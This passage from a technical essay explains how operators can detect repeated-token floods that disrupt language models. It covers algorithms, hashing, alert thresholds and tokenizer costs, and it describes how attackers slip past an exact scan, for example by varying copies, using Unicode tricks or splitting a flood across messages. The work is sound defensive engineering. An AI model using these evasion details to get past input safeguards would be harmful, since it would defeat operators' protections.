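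In *Finding Maximal Repetitions in a Word in Linear Time*, Kolpakov and Kucherov solve this by grouping the pairs into maximal repetitions. A maximal repetition is a stretch that contains at least two copies of its unit and can't be extended in either direction without breaking the pattern. In acababaee, for example, the pairs abab and baba belong to one maximal repetition, ababa. A row of 100,000 identical letters is also one maximal repetition. They prove that the number of maximal repetitions grows no faster than the length of the text, and that a program can find them all in linear time.

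*The "Runs" Theorem* (Bannai et al., 2014) gives a simpler algorithm and proves that a text of length n has fewer than n maximal repetitions, and that fewer than n/(k − 1) of them contain at least k copies. A text of 100,000 tokens therefore has fewer than 25,000 repetitions with five or more copies, so an attacker can't overload the detector with results. *Computing Runs on a General Alphabet* (Kosolobov, 2015) explains that the linear running time requires symbols that are whole numbers from a limited range, a condition that token numbers meet.

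These algorithms need the whole text in memory and are much harder to program correctly than the fixed-distance scan. Knuth and colleagues recall that Morris first wrote their method for a text editor in 1969, but his colleagues found the routine too complicated to understand, and several months later he found that their "fixes" had ruined it. The fixed-distance scan is probably enough for most operators, because the repeated strings known to disrupt models are mostly one or two tokens long. An operator who also wants to catch long repeated paragraphs could run the algorithm by Bannai and colleagues afterwards.

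### Copies that are not next to each other

An attacker can also separate the copies by putting a different sentence after each one. To find them, a program can compute a hash, a number derived from the content, for every stretch of 50 tokens and store it in a table. If a hash is already in the table, the program has probably found another copy.

A rolling hash updates the previous hash by removing the contribution of the token that leaves the stretch and adding that of the new one. Each update takes the same few steps, so a text of 100,000 tokens needs just under 100,000 updates. Computing each hash from scratch would mean reading every token 50 times. Because the scan checks every position, it also avoids the gaps between samples in ZugaShield's detector.

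The hash should be keyed, meaning that its calculation includes a secret number the program picks at random when it starts. Different stretches of text can have the same hash, and attackers who know the whole calculation can write many such stretches on purpose. A program that trusts the hashes would then report repetition where there is none. A program that checks each hit against all the earlier stretches with the same hash would get slower with every stretch, and 100,000 of them could require up to 5 billion comparisons, the same as the number of attempts the regex made. Attackers who don't know the secret number can't work out which stretches will have the same hash.

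A program can find scattered copies without hashes by using a suffix array, a list of all the positions in a text, sorted alphabetically by what follows each one. Identical passages end up next to each other in this list, so the program can find them by comparing neighbouring entries. *Efficient repeat finding via suffix arrays* (2013) describes and analyses an algorithm of this kind. Like the algorithms for maximal repetitions, it needs the whole text before it can start.

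### How much repetition is too much?

Ordinary text contains short repeats, such as double letters and rows of dashes, so the operator has to decide how many copies to accept. In Dropbox's test of 926 strings, the most effective ones took 124 copies to make GPT-3.5 skip a question. An alert at 100 copies would have caught every successful prompt in that test. Newer models may take more or fewer copies, but the operator has little better evidence for choosing a limit.

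An attacker could stay below this number by repeating each of a thousand phrases 20 times. The operator can catch this by also measuring coverage, the share of the text in repeated runs. The program marks every symbol in a run of at least four copies and divides the number of marked symbols by the total. A run of m matches at distance p covers m + p symbols, including the first copy. Each symbol counts only once, even if the run matches at several distances.

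Coverage alone, like a compression ratio for the whole input, would miss a flood inside a long document. The five-token phrase repeated three thousand times covers only 9 percent of the text when it appears alongside 400 pages of order records. The operator therefore needs one alert for a single long run and another for high coverage. Half the text might be a reasonable starting threshold for the coverage alert, but only a test on the shop's own files can show whether it causes too many false alarms.

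Many legitimate files would trigger these alerts. A spreadsheet with empty columns can contain long rows of commas, and an image stored as text can contain thousands of identical letters. The scan can't distinguish these from an attack, because they are literal repetition too.

The scan gives the start, length and unit of each run, so the software can shorten the run instead of rejecting the file. But removing commas from a spreadsheet can move values into the wrong columns, so any other program that has to read the order records as data should receive the original file.

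### What gets past an exact scan

A single changed symbol interrupts a run of matches. El Ghazi and Starikovskaya (2025), in *Streaming periodicity with mismatches, wildcards, and edits*, give the example abcabcabaabaaba, which is repetitive but has no short unit that repeats exactly. If each symbol is compared with the one three places later, 11 of the 12 comparisons match. The mismatch splits these matches into runs of five and six, so a scan for four copies, which needs nine matches in a row, misses the repetition.

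A developer can make the scan more tolerant by counting how many of the last 100 comparisons matched, instead of restarting the count after each mismatch. If an attacker adds a sixth token that changes with each copy of the five-token phrase, five out of six comparisons still match at a distance of 6, so an alert at 80 percent would catch it. This method requires no additional comparisons, but it fails if the attacker inserts a different number of tokens into each copy, because the copies are no longer a fixed distance apart.

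The tolerant version also causes more false alarms. Server logs often repeat the same message with a different time on each line. An exact scan usually doesn't flag these logs, which is an advantage over the compression ratio, but a tolerant scan would flag many of them. The operator can't avoid this by adjusting the threshold, because a log can repeat text in almost the same way as a flood that changes a number in each copy.

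Text can be highly repetitive without any unit occurring four times in a row. The first two Fibonacci words are b and a, and each later word is the previous word followed by the one before it, which gives ab, aba, abaab, abaababa and so on. Kolpakov and Kucherov note that these words are full of maximal repetitions, all with fewer than four copies. An exact scan for four copies would therefore find nothing at any distance. The tolerant version would easily catch a long Fibonacci word, since about 96 percent of symbols match the symbol 21 positions away. It's unclear whether such a text would disrupt a model as much as plain repetition does.

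Attackers can also vary the encoding of text without changing how it looks on screen. For example, they can alternate between é as one character and as an e followed by a separate accent. Unicode normalisation converts such variants to a standard form. The NFKC form also turns the wide letters used in East Asian text into ordinary ones. But NFKC doesn't replace a Cyrillic letter with the Latin one it resembles, or remove an invisible zero-width space. PromptShield has separate detectors for look-alike letters, invisible characters and text that changes under NFKC, so an operator could use it alongside the scan.

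The scan should run on the same text that the model will receive. For example, if the software merges neighbouring spaces and line breaks only in the detector's copy, 350 carriage returns become one and the detector finds nothing, but the model still receives all 350.

The scan also misses text that was never repetitive, which is a much larger gap. It passes a dozen novels, or thousands of paraphrases of one sentence, which a language model can easily write. Both can still cause truncation, compaction or dilution. The scan is therefore useful mainly against the disruption that repeated text itself causes. Even there, it would miss attacks like the one by Yona and colleagues on Llama 2, which needs no exact repetition.

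### Characters, tokens and the time limit

Scanning tokens takes much less work than scanning characters. At four characters to a token, the text is four times as long in characters and the 64-token limit becomes 256 characters, so a character scan needs 16 times as many comparisons. For the shop's order records, that is 164 million instead of 10 million, or 1.6 seconds instead of 0.1. Repeated tokens also seem to be what disrupts models, but the software has to use the model's own tokenizer to scan for them.

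Converting text to tokens can be slow on repetitive input. Jiang and Gong (2026) report in *Incremental BPE Tokenization* that OpenAI's tokenizer library, tiktoken, takes quadratic time on certain inputs. It normally limits the work by first splitting the text into short pieces with a regex, but Jiang and Gong warn that on long repetitions this type of regex can slow down or run out of the memory it uses to track its steps. A detector that tokenizes first could therefore stall before the scan begins.

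GitHub's *So many tokens, so little time* describes a tokenizer that takes linear time on any input. GitHub wrote it for its coding assistant Copilot, which has to process billions of files from untrusted users. The tokenizer can also stop counting once a text exceeds a set limit, so a size check doesn't have to read all of an enormous file. Jiang and Gong's tokenizer has a similar guarantee. Its worst-case time per byte depends only on the length of the longest token, which is fixed for each model.

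An operator who can't replace the tokenizer can scan the raw text for repeated units of up to 64 characters, or about 16 tokens. This takes about 0.4 seconds for the order records. The software can then shorten the repeated runs before it tokenizes the text.

The scan can also run while the text is arriving. The program compares each new symbol with each of the last 64 and updates a counter for each distance. It stores only the 64 counters and the last 64 symbols, about 512 bytes in total. It can raise an alert at the hundredth copy without waiting for the rest. If it keeps the counters from one message to the next, it can also find a flood that a customer splits into 150 messages with 20 copies each.

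Streaming algorithms, which read a text once with very little memory, can find longer repeated units. According to *Streaming Periodicity with Mismatches* (2017), one such algorithm finds the shortest unit that repeats exactly in a text of n tokens, using memory proportional to log² n, if that unit is no longer than half the text. Like the method of Knuth and colleagues, it applies to a text that repeats from beginning to end. El Ghazi and Starikovskaya's algorithm allows a set number of mismatches, but its running time includes a factor of log⁵ n, which is about 3 million for a million tokens. An ordinary server doesn't need the memory savings, and the algorithm would probably be far slower than the simple scan.

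With a limit of 64, the simple scan makes at most 59 million comparisons on Astra's full input of 922,000 tokens. That takes about 0.6 seconds, whether the text is a novel, a log or a flood written to slow the detector down. The operator can therefore finish the scan on every request and doesn't have to decide whether to block or allow a text that was only partly checked.
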